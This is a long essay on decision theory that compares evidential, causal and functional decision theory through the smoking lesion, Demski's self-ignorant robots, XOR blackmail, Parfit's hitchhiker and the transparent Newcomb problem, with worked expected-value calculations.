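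Neither of them explained in enough detail how deliberation gets her there, according to Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023). Skyrms had modelled this deliberation in Newcomb's problem and found that it often goes wrong. In his model, the agent's probability of performing an act rises while that act looks better than the alternative. As she grows more certain of what she will do, she learns more about herself, and her act tells her less about the box. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, one-boxing looks far better at first, at $900,000 against $101,000, so the agent moves towards it. As she approaches certainty, the gap between her two conditional probabilities of a full box shrinks. When it reaches a tenth of a percentage point, the acts look equally good and she stops, almost sure that she will take one box. She ends up certain of two-boxing only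 if she was nearly certain of it at the start.

Huttegger sees no reason for her to stop there, because her act still correlates with the contents of the box and so she still has something to learn about herself. He changes the model so that the two conditional probabilities keep approaching each other for as long as she reflects, even when the acts look equally good. She may move towards one-boxing for a while, but as the probabilities converge she starts to favour two-boxing, and she ends up certain that she will two-box. With the variables renamed, the same model applies to the smoking lesion, where reflection leads an agent who at first leans towards abstaining to smoke instead.

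Evidentialists who count winning the million in their theory's favor may not want this defense of smoking, because it also leads them to two-box. But Huttegger's result depends on the agent's beliefs and desires capturing everything she could learn from her act. If she thinks the predictor knows more about how she decides than she can find out by reflection, her choice can remain correlated with the prediction, and she may still one-box. Huttegger says that such an agent doesn't regard herself as acting with "integrity", meaning that she chooses purely on the basis of her beliefs, her desires and the decision rule she endorses. An EDT agent could then smoke in one problem and one-box in the other, provided that the lesion works through tastes she can inspect and the predictor knows something about how she decides that she can't find out.

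### Situations a theory's followers cannot enter

David Lewis, a leading defender of CDT, granted that the tickle defence works for fully rational agents. But he thought that a decision theory should also guide people who are only partly rational. Such a person may not know how strong her desires are until she acts on them, or something other than her beliefs and desires may be influencing her. Huttegger replies that we compare theories to find out which gives better guidance when followed properly. CDT is also demanding to follow, because a person has to identify and weigh every relevant causal relationship.

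Demski has defended EDT with a different argument, based on Soares's thesis that decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent. Some philosophers hold EDT responsible for its advice in the smoking lesion even if a population of EDT agents could never fit the statistics. Demski thinks Soares's thesis counts against these philosophers. Soares praises CDT and FDT agents for making false the description that says they take the $1, and Demski thinks that, by the same reasoning, EDT should get credit for making it impossible for its followers to be in the smoking lesion problem.

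The parity is real, but "credit" is too generous. Evidentialists who believe the table make it false by abstaining, which costs each of them $1,000, and just as many of them die. They have removed a correlation that wasn't harming them. Demski's argument does show that nobody can cite the lesion as a case in which well-informed EDT agents do badly.

There is also some reason to think that a decision theory must answer for every situation anyone can describe. Few people follow any decision theory, and someone who has smoked on impulse for years might reasonably ask an evidentialist whether to continue. It would be unhelpful to tell her that her situation can't arise. But if she acts on the answer, her choice comes from the advice rather than the impulse, so the statistic about impulsive smokers doesn't cover it. An evidentialist who notices this will tell her to smoke. The advice to abstain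 would make sense only if the lesion also affected who listens to advice. So even if EDT must answer for this situation, the case counts against it only when its followers read the frequencies carelessly.

### Fair and unfair problems

One-boxers ask two-boxers why they aren't rich if they are so smart, and two-boxers answer that the difference is due to the boxes they were given. Lewis objected to comparing the theories this way in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), writing that "the riches were reserved for the irrational".

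Lewis asked whether one-boxers must accept the principle behind this reply, that a good enough predictor could enrich irrational people whatever rationality turned out to be. He concluded, to his regret, that they need not. He imagined a predictor who announces that she will leave the million only for people she expects to choose irrationally by EDT's standard. With the usual sums, EDT recommends one-boxing when the agent's probability of a million given one-boxing exceeds the probability given two-boxing by more than 0.001. No size of this gap is consistent with the predictor's policy. If the gap is smaller than 0.001, one-boxing is irrational, so the predictor rewards it and the gap rises to close to 1. If the gap is larger, two-boxing is irrational, so she rewards that and the gap falls to about −1. If the gap is exactly 0.001, neither choice is irrational, so she never leaves the million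 and the gap must be about zero.

So an EDT agent can't truthfully be told, as part of a problem, that she will be rewarded for violating EDT. Someone suggested to Lewis that an agent already certain of two-boxing would escape the contradiction, since her probability of a million given one-boxing would be undefined. Lewis answered that an agent who is certain what she will do has finished deliberating. He called the dispute a standoff, in which each side can consistently keep thinking the other's argument proves nothing.

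Yudkowsky and Soares deny that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. They imagine "alphabetical decision theory", whose followers choose whichever act comes first in the alphabet. A predictor who enriched those people and punished everyone else would be unfair. Newcomb's predictor punishes two-boxers, but any agent can avoid the punishment by predictably taking one box, for whatever reason. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't yet state the distinction between fair and unfair problems precisely. If a game punishes every player who makes the same choice as a copy of a particular FDT agent, the payoffs depend only on what each player does, yet that agent always loses.

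The smoking lesion doesn't punish anybody for following a theory, but it fails their standard of fairness because the EDT agent's beliefs are false. It also shows that the question about riches is easy to misapply. Abstainers in the table average about $932,000 and smokers $501,000, but abstaining didn't cause the difference. To test the theories, we have to compare their followers. If everybody enjoys smoking, the average is $794,000 in a population of evidentialists who believe the table and $795,000 in a population of CDT or FDT agents. The same comparison in Newcomb's problem favours EDT over CDT by a wide margin.

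### Robots that do not know their own tastes

In *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Demski tried to reformulate the smoking lesion so that EDT agents could actually face it. The agents are robots with two separate modules. One holds the robot's beliefs, which include nothing about its own utility function. The other combines those beliefs with the utility function to choose an act. The first module has no access to the second's workings, so the robot can learn about its utility function only from what it does, which rules out the tickle defence.

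Half the robots love smoking and half are indifferent to it but dislike the expense. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every robot on it, whether or not it smokes. The robots know all this but haven't seen the list.

| Robot | Smokes, destroyed | Smokes, spared | Abstains, destroyed | Abstains, spared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover | −90 | 10 | −100 | 0 |
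| Indifferent | −101 | −1 | −100 | 0 |

The robots follow EDT, except that each occasionally smokes at random, say once in a thousand choices. If smoke-lovers smoked only at this random rate, smoking would not be evidence of being a smoke-lover. They would value smoking at −40 and abstaining at −50, so they would start to smoke. If they always smoked, smoking would mean almost certain destruction and abstaining almost certain safety, so they would stop. They therefore settle at a rate in between. One commenter on the essay calculated that, with equal numbers of each type, smoke-lovers smoke at 1.5 times the random rate. A robot that smokes then has a 60% chance of being a smoke-lover, and both acts are worth −50 to a smoke-lover, so it has no reason to change. When smoke-lovers make up more than 90% of the robots, smoking gives a robot less new evidence about its type, and smoke-lovers smoke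 much more, about 53% of the time when they make up 95%.

These robots have accurate beliefs. The problem doesn't stipulate how often anyone smokes, because that follows from how the robots choose. Yet the EDT smoke-lovers nearly always turn down a pleasure worth 10, and the hunter destroys them anyway. CDT smoke-lovers in the same situation smoke and are 10 better off. Demski argues that choosing a policy in advance doesn't help the EDT robots either, because there is no useful state of greater ignorance from which they could choose it. Demski concedes that this is a bad design for an agent, but considers it a realistic extrapolation of current AI systems and a passable model of how people can be ignorant of their own values. One could also conclude that such robots shouldn't be built, without changing EDT.

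A commenter replied that the same design makes trouble for CDT. Suppose the robots no longer care whether they live or die. Smoking makes a smoke-lover happy but then terribly ill, so it is worth 10 if the hunter comes before the illness does and −90 otherwise. Smoking is worth −100 to the other robots, and abstaining is worth 0 to everyone. The hunter will certainly destroy every smoke-lover, so a smoke-lover that smokes gets 10. But a CDT smoke-lover gives itself only even odds of being one:

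0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40

It abstains. An EDT smoke-lover reasons that only smoke-lovers would ever choose to smoke. If it smokes, it must be a smoke-lover, and smoking is then worth about 10, so it chooses to smoke.

EDT's success here is less secure than the commenter suggests. If both types smoke only at random and equally often, smoking is no evidence of a robot's type, so the EDT smoke-lover also expects −40 from smoking and abstains. It prefers smoking only when more than 90% of the robots that smoke are smoke-lovers. Smoking and abstaining are therefore both self-sustaining habits, as both beliefs were in the cosmic ray case.

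Another commenter defended CDT by retelling the example with a magic sword. The sword guides a good person to heroic deeds and makes an evil one itch for life, and nobody knows which kind of person they are. Someone who is good but thinks she may well be evil is right to leave the sword alone. She might infer that she is good from a warm feeling at the thought of wielding it, but the robots are designed not to have such extra information. On this defence, the CDT robot makes the best choice it can with what it knows.

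Even with this defence, EDT's loss is harder to excuse than CDT's. In the sword example, the right choice depends on a fact the agent lacks. In Demski's original case, a smoke-lover is better off smoking whether or not the hunter comes for it, so it can tell that it should smoke without that information.

The first commenter blamed both failures on a mismatch in the robots' calculations. A smoke-lover allows that it may be an indifferent robot, but still evaluates that possibility using a smoke-lover's preferences. If it used each type's own preferences for the case in which it is that type, both types would make the same calculation and act alike, so its act would not reveal its type. Demski suggested that the robot instead update on an act, then calculate how much better that act is than the alternative while holding the updated probabilities fixed. This works in the original case but fails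 in the commenter's, where a robot that updates on abstaining concludes that it is probably indifferent to smoking and so credits itself with escaping the illness.

The two-function version of FDT gets both cases right. Setting the smoke-loving function's output to "smoke" affects only the worlds in which the robot is a smoke-lover. With even odds, that adds 0.5 × 10 = 5 in both the original case and the commenter's. But to get this result, the FDT robot intervenes on the function it actually runs, and its beliefs don't specify which function that is. Anyone who defends CDT with the magic sword could fairly object that the FDT robot is using information it was not supposed to have.

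## XOR blackmail: an honest letter whose truth depends on the reply

A defender of EDT can dismiss Demski's robots as badly designed, but not the agent in XOR blackmail. She can know her own desires perfectly and have accurate beliefs about her situation, and if she follows EDT she still hands over money that does nothing for her. Soares and Levinstein use the case in place of the smoking lesion for this reason. ("XOR" is short for "exclusive or". Joining two statements with it gives a statement that is true when exactly one of them is.)

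A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. She doesn't know whether to believe it. A predictor who is greedy, but has a strong reputation for honesty, finds out whether the rumour is true and drafts a letter asking for $1,000. In it she declares that she has sent the letter if and only if exactly one of these statements is true:

- the house has no termites, and the homeowner will pay on receiving the letter;
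- the house has termites, and the homeowner will not pay on receiving the letter.

The predictor then works out what the homeowner would do on receiving such a letter, and she follows her stated rule for when to send it. For now, suppose she is a perfect predictor. If the letter arrives, should the homeowner pay?

In LessWrong's *termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects to the name "blackmail" because the word normally means something else. A blackmailer threatens harm, but the predictor didn't put the termites there and will do nothing to a homeowner who refuses to pay.

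### Four combinations of letter and termites

If a homeowner who would pay has termites, both of the predictor's statements are false, so she gets no letter. If she has no termites, exactly one statement is true, so she gets the letter. A homeowner who would refuse gets the letter only if she has termites. Each disposition therefore rules out two of the four combinations of having termites or not and getting the letter or not.

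| Combination | Can happen to a payer? | Can happen to a refuser? | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter, termites | No | Yes | $1,000,000 |
| No letter, termites | Yes | No | $1,000,000 |
| Letter, no termites | Yes | No | $1,000 |
| No letter, no termites | No | Yes | $0 |

Let t be the probability of termites before any letter comes. The expected losses are

payer: 1,000,000t + 1,000(1 − t)

refuser: 1,000,000t

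Suppose one house in ten has termites, and compare 1,000 payers with 1,000 refusers. Termites ruin 100 houses in each group. The predictor sends 900 letters to the payers and collects $900,000. She sends 100 letters to the refusers and collects nothing.

A predictor who only wanted money would not write to refusers. Yudkowsky suggests that the predictor might do so to build credibility with EDT agents, and points out that the refusers then get a free warning about their termites. A payer with termites gets no letter, and she could take its absence as a warning only if she knew that the predictor was sending such letters.

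### Why the EDT agent pays

The EDT agent has the letter and knows that it is true. Given the letter, her probability of termites is zero conditional on paying and one conditional on refusing. She expects to lose $1,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 if she refuses, so she pays.

The payer is right that she has no termites, because the predictor sends the letter to payers only when their houses have none. But her payment does not get rid of termites. If her house had been infested, it would have stayed infested, and the predictor would not have sent her the letter.

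CDT and FDT agents could make the cosmic ray stipulation false. They can't do the same to the letter, because an honest predictor will not send a letter that its reader would make false. If the house is clean, an EDT agent would respond to the letter by paying, which makes it true, while a CDT or FDT agent would make it false by refusing, so only the EDT agent receives it. The whole problem, including the rumour and the predictor, therefore accurately describes the situation of agents who follow any of the three theories. By Demski's test, it can be used to compare the theories, unlike the cosmic ray problem.

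The tickle defence fails here because the predictor forecasts the act itself, so more self-knowledge would not help the EDT agent. Suppose the homeowner is 99% sure that she will pay. Once she has the letter, she is also 99% sure that she has no termites. But her comparison between paying and refusing stays the same, because refusing would still mean termites for certain. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that she pays even with perfect self-knowledge.

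They also rule out ratification, Jeffrey's proposal that an agent should choose only an act that still looks best on the supposition that she has decided on it. Suppose the homeowner has decided to pay. If she then refused, a perfect predictor would have foreseen that too, so refusing would still mean she has termites, a million-dollar loss. This holds because the predictor's letter concerns what she will do, not just what she decides. If the predictor forecast only her decision, a homeowner who had decided to pay could refuse at the last moment, save $1,000 and learn nothing bad about her house. Paying would then fail Jeffrey's test and refusing would pass it.

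Yudkowsky and Soares see only one way to keep an EDT agent from paying, which is to make her certain that she will refuse, so that she never considers paying. They cite the philosopher James M. Joyce against this remedy. If an agent does well only after someone else identifies the best act and convinces her that she will perform it, her theory has not guided her choice.

### How CDT and FDT agents refuse

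The CDT agent refuses because any termites are already there and nothing she does now causes or removes them, so paying costs her $1,000 whatever her probability of termites. The FDT agent chooses what her decision function outputs when she sees the letter. That output affects when the predictor writes to her, but not whether she has termites. By the expected losses worked out above, refusing is better by $1,000(1 − t).

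Their reasons differ. Suppose each agent has received the letter, her house is full of termites, and we ask her what would have happened if she had paid. The CDT agent answers that the letter would still have come, the termites would still be there, and she would have lost $1,001,000. That would mean a perfect predictor had made a mistake. The FDT agent answers that the predictor would not have written to her, and she would still have lost $1,000,000 to the termites.

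Soares and Levinstein make a mistake here. Their FDT agent reasons that if she has termites and were to pay, she would lose $1,001,000, which is the CDT agent's figure. But an agent disposed to pay never gets the letter if she has termites, so she never pays in that case. By FDT's reasoning, a disposition to pay therefore makes no difference if she has termites and costs her $1,000 if she doesn't, which is still enough reason to refuse.

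Both agents rely on a model in which their choice cannot affect whether there are termites, and a bad rule for building that model can lead an agent to pay. One proposed rule, the "law of logical causality", requires an agent to treat an event as causally downstream of her act if learning of the event would change her probability for the act. A comment by tetraspace grouping on the Alignment Forum reconstructs why an agent who follows this rule pays. Once she has the letter, learning that she has termites would make her certain she refuses, and learning that she has none would make her certain she pays. The rule therefore treats the termites as downstream of her choice, so she pays to get rid of them.

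### Judging the reply before or after the letter

The anonymous commenter in the MIRI exchange found this suspicious. A homeowner who never pays gets the letter only when she has termites. But a homeowner who has the letter and pays must be free of termites, since otherwise there would be a contradiction. She therefore seems able to change, now, whether her house is infested. The commenter concluded that never paying is the best strategy at the outset, but that paying is best given that a letter will come. The commenter thought this oddity arose because the agent intervenes on her algorithm while conditioning on a fact that depends on it. The commenter would have preferred to work through the case from the beginning with stated probabilities.

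Soares accepts that refusing is best before the letter arrives and denies that receiving it changes this. Paying wastes $1,000 whatever the homeowner has learned. Because the predictor is accurate, a homeowner who would pay gets the letter only when her house is clean, and one who would refuse gets it only when she has termites. Her choice affects when the letter comes but not whether she has termites, so she should ask whether getting it only when her house is clean is worth $1,000.

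He recommends that someone already holding the letter allow that "letter and no termites" may turn out to be a contradictory combination. She should act as though she might be in that situation and refuse to pay, which makes the combination contradictory. She should not reason that, because she has received the letter and the universe is consistent, paying means she has no termites.

Soares argues that it is worth planning for a contradictory situation, even though nobody can ever be in one, because the predictor has to consider it. Before writing to the owner of a clean house, she must work out what the owner would do with the letter. If the owner would refuse to pay, the letter would be false, so the predictor, who is honest, doesn't send it. As Soares puts it, "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked". Levinstein compares this to backward induction in game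 theory, where one works out what players would do at a point that rational players would never reach.

The commenter, not fully persuaded, replied that FDT may be best beforehand, but that an agent who cares about her own life from now on, and not about other instances of her algorithm, should do whatever is best given what she has learned, "as per CDT". This is a serious objection to FDT in general, but it gives the homeowner no reason to pay, because a CDT agent treats the letter as settled, considers only what her act causes, and refuses.

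An agent can therefore accept the letter as a fact and still refuse to pay. She can also treat her choices as evidence and still refuse, provided she chooses early enough. An evidentialist who picks a policy before any letter comes finds termites equally likely whether she conditions on paying or on refusing, so she prefers to refuse. She pays only if she accepts the letter as settled and then treats her act as further evidence. If t is 10%, an EDT agent who foresaw the letter would pay up to $900 to bind herself to refuse. If she could not bind herself, she would pay the $1,000 when the letter came.

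### Predictors who make mistakes

Soares told the commenter that the problem still works if the predictor is right only 99% of the time, and that it can probably work at 51% accuracy if termite damage costs sufficiently more than the payment. He did not work out the figures. The calculation here again takes t to be 10%, and assumes that the forecast is equally likely to be right whether or not the homeowner pays and whether or not she has termites. The predictor can now state only that she sent the letter based on her forecast.

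Write a for her accuracy. A homeowner with termites who pays gets the letter only if the predictor wrongly expected her to refuse, which has probability 1 − a. One without termites who pays gets it with probability a. The chance of termites, given the letter and paying, is therefore

t(1 − a) / [t(1 − a) + (1 − t)a]

For refusing, a and 1 − a change places.

| Accuracy | Chance of termites if she pays | Chance of termites if she refuses | Expected loss if she pays | Expected loss if she refuses |
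|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 99% | 0.1% | 91.7% | $2,121 | $916,667 |
| 51% | 9.6% | 10.4% | $97,457 | $103,659 |

The EDT agent pays in every row of the table, so Soares's claim holds with the original dollar amounts. Before any letter arrives, her policy of paying has an expected cost of $892 with the 99% predictor and $508 with the 51% predictor. Whether she pays also depends on how common termites are. If only one house in a hundred has them, then with the 51% predictor her expected damage is about $792 lower if she pays than if she doesn't. That is less than the payment demanded, so she refuses.

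These figures also rule out the commenter's suspicion that a contradiction in the set-up causes the trouble. With a fallible predictor, all four combinations can occur. Out of 1,000 refusers, 900 have clean houses, and a predictor with 99% accuracy sends about nine of them a letter by mistake. No one can force a contradiction in this version, and the EDT agent still pays.

An earlier version of the case is more dramatic and less robust. In Soares and Fallenstein's Evidential Blackmail problem, the agent is an artificial trader that has invested in a company whose chief executive is the subject of rumours. It gives a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can read its source code finds out whether there will be a scandal. She sends it a message asking for $100 million if and only if there is no scandal and it would pay, or there is a scandal and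 it would refuse. Once the message has come, an EDT agent prefers losing $100 million to losing $150 million, and pays. The two policies have these expected costs:

refusing: 0.004 × 150 = $0.6 million

paying: 0.6 + 0.996 × 100 = $100.2 million

The policy of paying costs 167 times as much as refusing here, compared with less than 1% more in the termite case with t at 10%. The researcher can also expect to send a payer her message, and collect, in 996 cases out of 1,000.

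Soares and Fallenstein make the researcher a perfect predictor for simplicity, but with their numbers, an EDT trader pays only if she is right at least about 99.8% of the time. Scandals are so rare that if she were right 99% of the time, most of the messages she sent to refusers would be mistakes. An EDT trader that got the message would then put the chance of a scandal, given that it refuses, at only 28%. Refusing would have an expected loss of about $43 million, so the trader would refuse.

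### What an evidentialist can say

Lewis charged EDT with "managing the news", or choosing acts for the good news they bring rather than the good they do. Ahmed's *Evidential Decision Theory* (2021) defends the theory and argues that attending to what our decisions reveal leads to better ones. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) reports his reply to Lewis, which is that the charge has several senses, some of which apply to every standard decision theory and some of which don't apply even to EDT. He prefers to reserve the charge for agents who tamper with their own beliefs, for example by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine, and EDT doesn't recommend doing that. This defence fits the homeowner well, since she ends up with a true belief that her house is clean when she pays. Her critics, however, accuse her of wasting $1,000, not of deceiving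 herself.

The evidentialist has a better reply, adapted from an argument about riches that Ahmed and Huw Price have used in EDT's favour. If everyone can see that one option has a higher average return than another, then it foreseeably does better. Among homeowners who hold the letter, payers lose $1,000 and refusers lose $1,000,000. The evidentialist hasn't picked this group to suit herself, because the homeowner knows that she has the letter, and it seems perverse to tell her to reason as though she didn't. A two-boxer, by contrast, can't know that her box is full when she points out that, among people with a full box, those who take both do best.

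The predictor chose whom to write to by looking at how they would reply. She wrote to payers with clean houses and to refusers with termites, so comparing the two groups of letter-holders amounts to comparing good houses with bad ones. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, distinguishes doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions. The $999,000 difference between the letter-holders is due to their opportunities. If we compare all payers with all refusers, each group has the same share of termites, and the payers are poorer by the amount they sent the predictor. An evidentialist who insists that only letter-holders face the choice has to explain why we should compare only them here, when in Newcomb's problem she comes out rich by a comparison of everyone who follows each theory.

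Isaacs and Levinstein think XOR blackmail supports Lewis's charge, but they prefer a case without an exotic predictor. John's captors have tossed a fair coin and will torture him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds they show him a light, which is red with probability 90% if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads. When he sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure that any later light is also red. They erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he chooses the same way every time he sees red. If he doesn't pay, a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he does, the light may be red because he paid in the first round, so the chance is about 87%. (This figure comes from a version in which the lights also differ in brightness, which avoids a dispute about how to reason when two experiences are exactly alike.) An EDT agent who cares far more about torture than about a dollar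 therefore pays.

The coin has already landed, and payers face torture exactly as often as non-payers. John's willingness to pay only means that he sees red lights more often, which makes each one weaker evidence of torture. Similarly, the homeowner's willingness to pay affects when she gets a letter, not whether she has termites. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that a ratification requirement would plausibly change EDT's verdict about John. It would not change the verdict about the homeowner, so a defender of EDT who adopts it to avoid John's one-dollar payment still has to explain why the homeowner should pay $1,000.

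## Parfit's hitchhiker and transparent boxes: observations that presuppose a choice

When the homeowner in XOR blackmail opens her letter, she still doesn't know whether she has termites, so if she follows EDT, she can treat her reply as evidence about them. In Parfit's hitchhiker and the transparent Newcomb problem, the agent can already see what the predictor did, and can tell from that what she is about to choose.

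A traveller is dying in the desert, and she values her life at $1,000,000. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 and hand it over when they arrive. The driver can't enforce the deal, but she is a perfect predictor and leaves behind anyone who would keep the money. The traveller is now at a cash machine in the city. Should she pay?

Yudkowsky and Soares credit the transparent Newcomb problem to Gary Drescher. The amounts of money are the same as in the original problem, but the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor filled box B if and only if she expected the agent to leave box A behind after seeing both boxes full. The agent sees that both are full. Should the agent take both?

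If the predictor is perfect, each case has only two possible histories. In Parfit's hitchhiker, the traveller either reaches the city and pays or stays in the desert. In the transparent boxes problem, the agent either finds box B full and takes only that box, or finds it empty. The payoffs also cover reaching the city without paying and leaving with $1,001,000, but neither outcome can happen.

Many people feel that the traveller should pay, yet the most common view of the transparent boxes is that the agent should take both. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is inconsistent, because in both problems the agent gets something worth $1,000,000 if and only if the predictor expects her to give up $1,000 afterwards. They suspect the framing misleads people, who see the thousand dollars in plain view in the boxes problem but picture the desert in the hitchhiker problem. Cheating someone who has just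 saved your life also seems wrong for moral reasons.

### One chance in a billion

An EDT traveller evaluates keeping the money by conditioning on being in the city and keeping it. If she is certain that the driver is perfect, that combination has probability zero and the value is undefined. Under the rule that Yudkowsky and Soares attach to EDT, she then doesn't consider keeping the money. Only paying is left, so she pays, and the driver foresees this and rescues her. Without the rule, EDT recommends neither act.

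If the traveller allows that the driver might make mistakes, and gives some probability to keeping the money, both values are defined. Keeping the money costs her nothing and paying costs $1,000, however unlikely a mistake is, because she can see that she is in the city, and supposing either act doesn't change that. So she would keep the money, and a good driver will nearly always foresee this and leave her behind. The table assumes that the driver is equally accurate about people who would pay and people who wouldn't, and that the traveller knows the driver's accuracy.

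| Driver's accuracy | What an EDT traveller would do in the city | Her expected loss | Expected loss of someone who would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Keep the money | $990,000 | $10,990 |
| 99.99% | Keep the money | $999,900 | $1,100 |
| 100% | Pay | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The EDT traveller's expected loss rises to almost a million dollars as the driver becomes more accurate, then falls to a thousand when the driver is perfect. Strictly, the fall depends on her believing that the driver is perfect. If the driver is perfect but she thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance of error, she dies in the desert.

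The transparent boxes work the same way. When both boxes are full, taking both is worth $1,001,000 and taking one is worth $1,000,000, so an EDT agent takes both unless she is certain that she won't. CDT agents take both boxes, and keep their money once they reach the city, even if they are certain that the predictor is perfect, because CDT doesn't divide by the probability of the act.

An EDT agent might still take one box if she has doubts about who she is. *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem* considers predictors who simulate the agent, and finds that uncertainty about whether one is the simulation can help an evidentialist. Suppose the predictor shows a simulated agent a full box and watches what she does. An agent who sees a full box then gives some probability s to being the simulated one. If she cares about what the real agent gets, and expects both to act alike, her options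 are worth

one box: 1,000,000

both boxes: (1 − s) × 1,001,000 + s × 1,000 = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000s

She takes one box if s is more than one in a thousand. But this won't help her if the predictor works out her choice by general reasoning, without simulating her.

### Why the FDT agent pays

An FDT traveller uses the fact that she is in the city to identify which output of her decision function to intervene on, namely the one for someone who has arrived. If she sets it to "keep the money", the driver foresees this and leaves her in the desert. If she sets it to "pay", she is in the city and $1,000 poorer. She therefore pays, whether the driver is perfect or right 99% of the time.

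For the transparent boxes, Yudkowsky and Soares use a 99% predictor and write q for the probability that the agent would take both boxes if she found box B empty. Apart from a slip in their arithmetic, which the figures here correct, their calculation is

one box on seeing it full: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000q = 990,000 + 10q

both boxes on seeing it full: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000q = 10,010 + 990q

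One-boxing does far better whatever q is. The agent calculates this while looking at the million dollars. She treats her reasoning as something the predictor has examined and her own body may or may not be carrying out, depending on what the predictor found.

EDT and FDT agents choose differently here because EDT agents take what they have seen as settled. An evidentialist choosing a policy in the desert, before the driver has judged her, would compare the expected losses in the table and choose to pay. A CDT agent would too, since her policy could still influence the driver's judgement. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind yourself to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though you had. Some causal decision theorists, including Joyce, deny this, though they accept that a rational agent may want to bind herself now against a choice that will be rational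 later. Their position seems coherent, but they can't call the traveller's predicament a fluke, because they can foresee it.

### Where a refuting agent ends up

Soares compares the traveller's position with the problem of the cookie and the bonk. If the hitchhiker story starts at the cash machine, she has a choice between losing nothing and losing $1,000, and is told as part of the problem that she will lose the $1,000. She could refute that by walking away, just as the agent in the other problem could refute its statement by reaching for the cookie.

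In Soares's view, both agents need to know what happens to those who would make the statement false. The cookie problem omits this. If such people get two cookies, the agent should reach for the cookie. If they die alone in the desert, she should take the bonk. The hitchhiker story already includes this information.

| Problem | Act that would refute the statement | Payoff listed for it | What happens to an agent who would do it |
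|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie or bonk | Take the cookie | A cookie | The author hasn't specified it |
| Hitchhiker | Keep the money | No loss | She dies in the desert |
| Transparent boxes | Take both full boxes | $1,001,000 | She finds box B empty and can get $1,000 |

Soares therefore denies that an FDT traveller turns down a guaranteed payoff, since a perfect driver never lets anyone have it. He extends the argument to fallible drivers by treating the cases in which they reason correctly separately from those in which they don't. He grants that it is odd for someone at a cash machine to picture herself dying in the desert, but replies that the problem's designer showed her a consequence of her choice before she made it, and that it isn't her job to keep the story consistent. He thinks that in ordinary life people reach the right answer through a sense of honour, paying because they said they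 would.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith objects that what the traveller pictures is false, because she is already in the city and will still be there if she keeps the money. He suggests that saying false things about what would happen is worse than giving strange advice about what is rational. Soares accepts this as a fair objection to his view but maintains that what the traveller pictures is true. He argues that nobody can find a traveller whom the driver judged correctly and took to the city, but who then didn't pay. He adds that CDT agents are the ones with false beliefs about what would happen, because when they choose, they imagine that a perfect driver has made a mistake.

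Everyone agrees that no traveller keeps the money after a perfect driver takes her to the city, but that doesn't settle the dispute. When we suppose that this traveller keeps the money, we have to give up either the assumption that she is in the city or the assumption that the driver judged her correctly, and the dispute is about which. People usually hold the past fixed when they talk about what would have happened, which favours Carlsmith. But doing so here means giving up the driver's perfect accuracy, which is also part of the problem statement.

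Carlsmith also tries out an argument for the traveller not to pay. Either she would be in the desert if she didn't pay, or she would still be at the cash machine. By not paying, she shows that she is in the second case, where not paying is the right choice, so she keeps the money. Soares replies that she is treating the driver's accuracy as something she controls. He adds that people who reason like this expect to die if they are stranded again, and that blackmailers can exploit them. At first he said he knew of nobody who seriously defended a theory that recommends taking one box when box B is opaque and both when it is transparent. Carlsmith pointed out that EDT recommends this, and Soares conceded the point.

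### What the driver predicts about someone she never rescues

In Soares's account, the driver knows what a traveller would do in the city even if the driver never takes her there. Chris Leong, in *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, asks what such a prediction is about. If a traveller never pays, a driver who predicts perfectly won't take her to the city, so supposing that she is there contradicts the rest of the story. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so we can prove both that she would pay and that she wouldn't, and the driver has nothing definite to predict.

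Leong considers a driver with a tiny chance of error. She draws a number from 1 to 10,000, picks up everybody if it is 1, and otherwise judges perfectly. Even if she draws 120, we can easily imagine that she had drawn 1 and brought a never-payer to the city. But an agent, such as the EDT traveller, might want to treat a perfect driver differently from a nearly perfect one, so we can't infer from its behaviour towards one how it would behave towards the other.

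Another idea is that the driver checks whether the traveller could consistently be in the city and picks her up if so. This doesn't explain why a never-payer's presence there would be inconsistent. Leong argues that she can't have committed herself to refusing to pay in an impossible situation if that commitment has no clear meaning and all impossible situations are logically equivalent.

Leong's solution is to distinguish a situation from an input that represents it. He describes each stage of the story with a hole where the traveller's decision procedure goes, and gives each description a number:

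- 1: she is in the desert, before the driver decides;
- 2: she is in the city, and the driver has predicted that she will pay;
- 3: she is still in the desert, and the driver has predicted that she won't pay.

The traveller's observations determine a number. If she has seen the desert and then the city, it is 2. Her decision procedure receives only the number and returns an act. Nobody can put a never-payer in the city, but anyone who knows her procedure can work out what it returns for the number 2. Leong defines the driver's prediction as that act. He compares two simple procedures, shown here with the payoffs used above:

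| Procedure | Act it returns for input 2 | What the driver does | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | Pay | Takes her to the city | $1,000 |
| Never pay | Keep the money | Leaves her in the desert | $1,000,000 |

The story in which the traveller reaches the city is consistent for the first traveller. The driver takes the number that encodes this story and works out what the second traveller's procedure would do with it as input. If the second traveller ever received that input, she could conclude that her model of the driver was wrong, and she would still refuse to pay.

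This definition also covers agents who follow the three theories. Given input 2, a CDT agent's procedure returns "keep the money" and an FDT agent's procedure returns "pay". An EDT agent's procedure returns "pay" if she is certain that the driver is a perfect predictor, and "keep the money" if she has any doubt.

Leong later realised that updateless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT, already works in much the same way. His essay makes explicit that a policy must include a response even to observations the agent could never make without contradiction.

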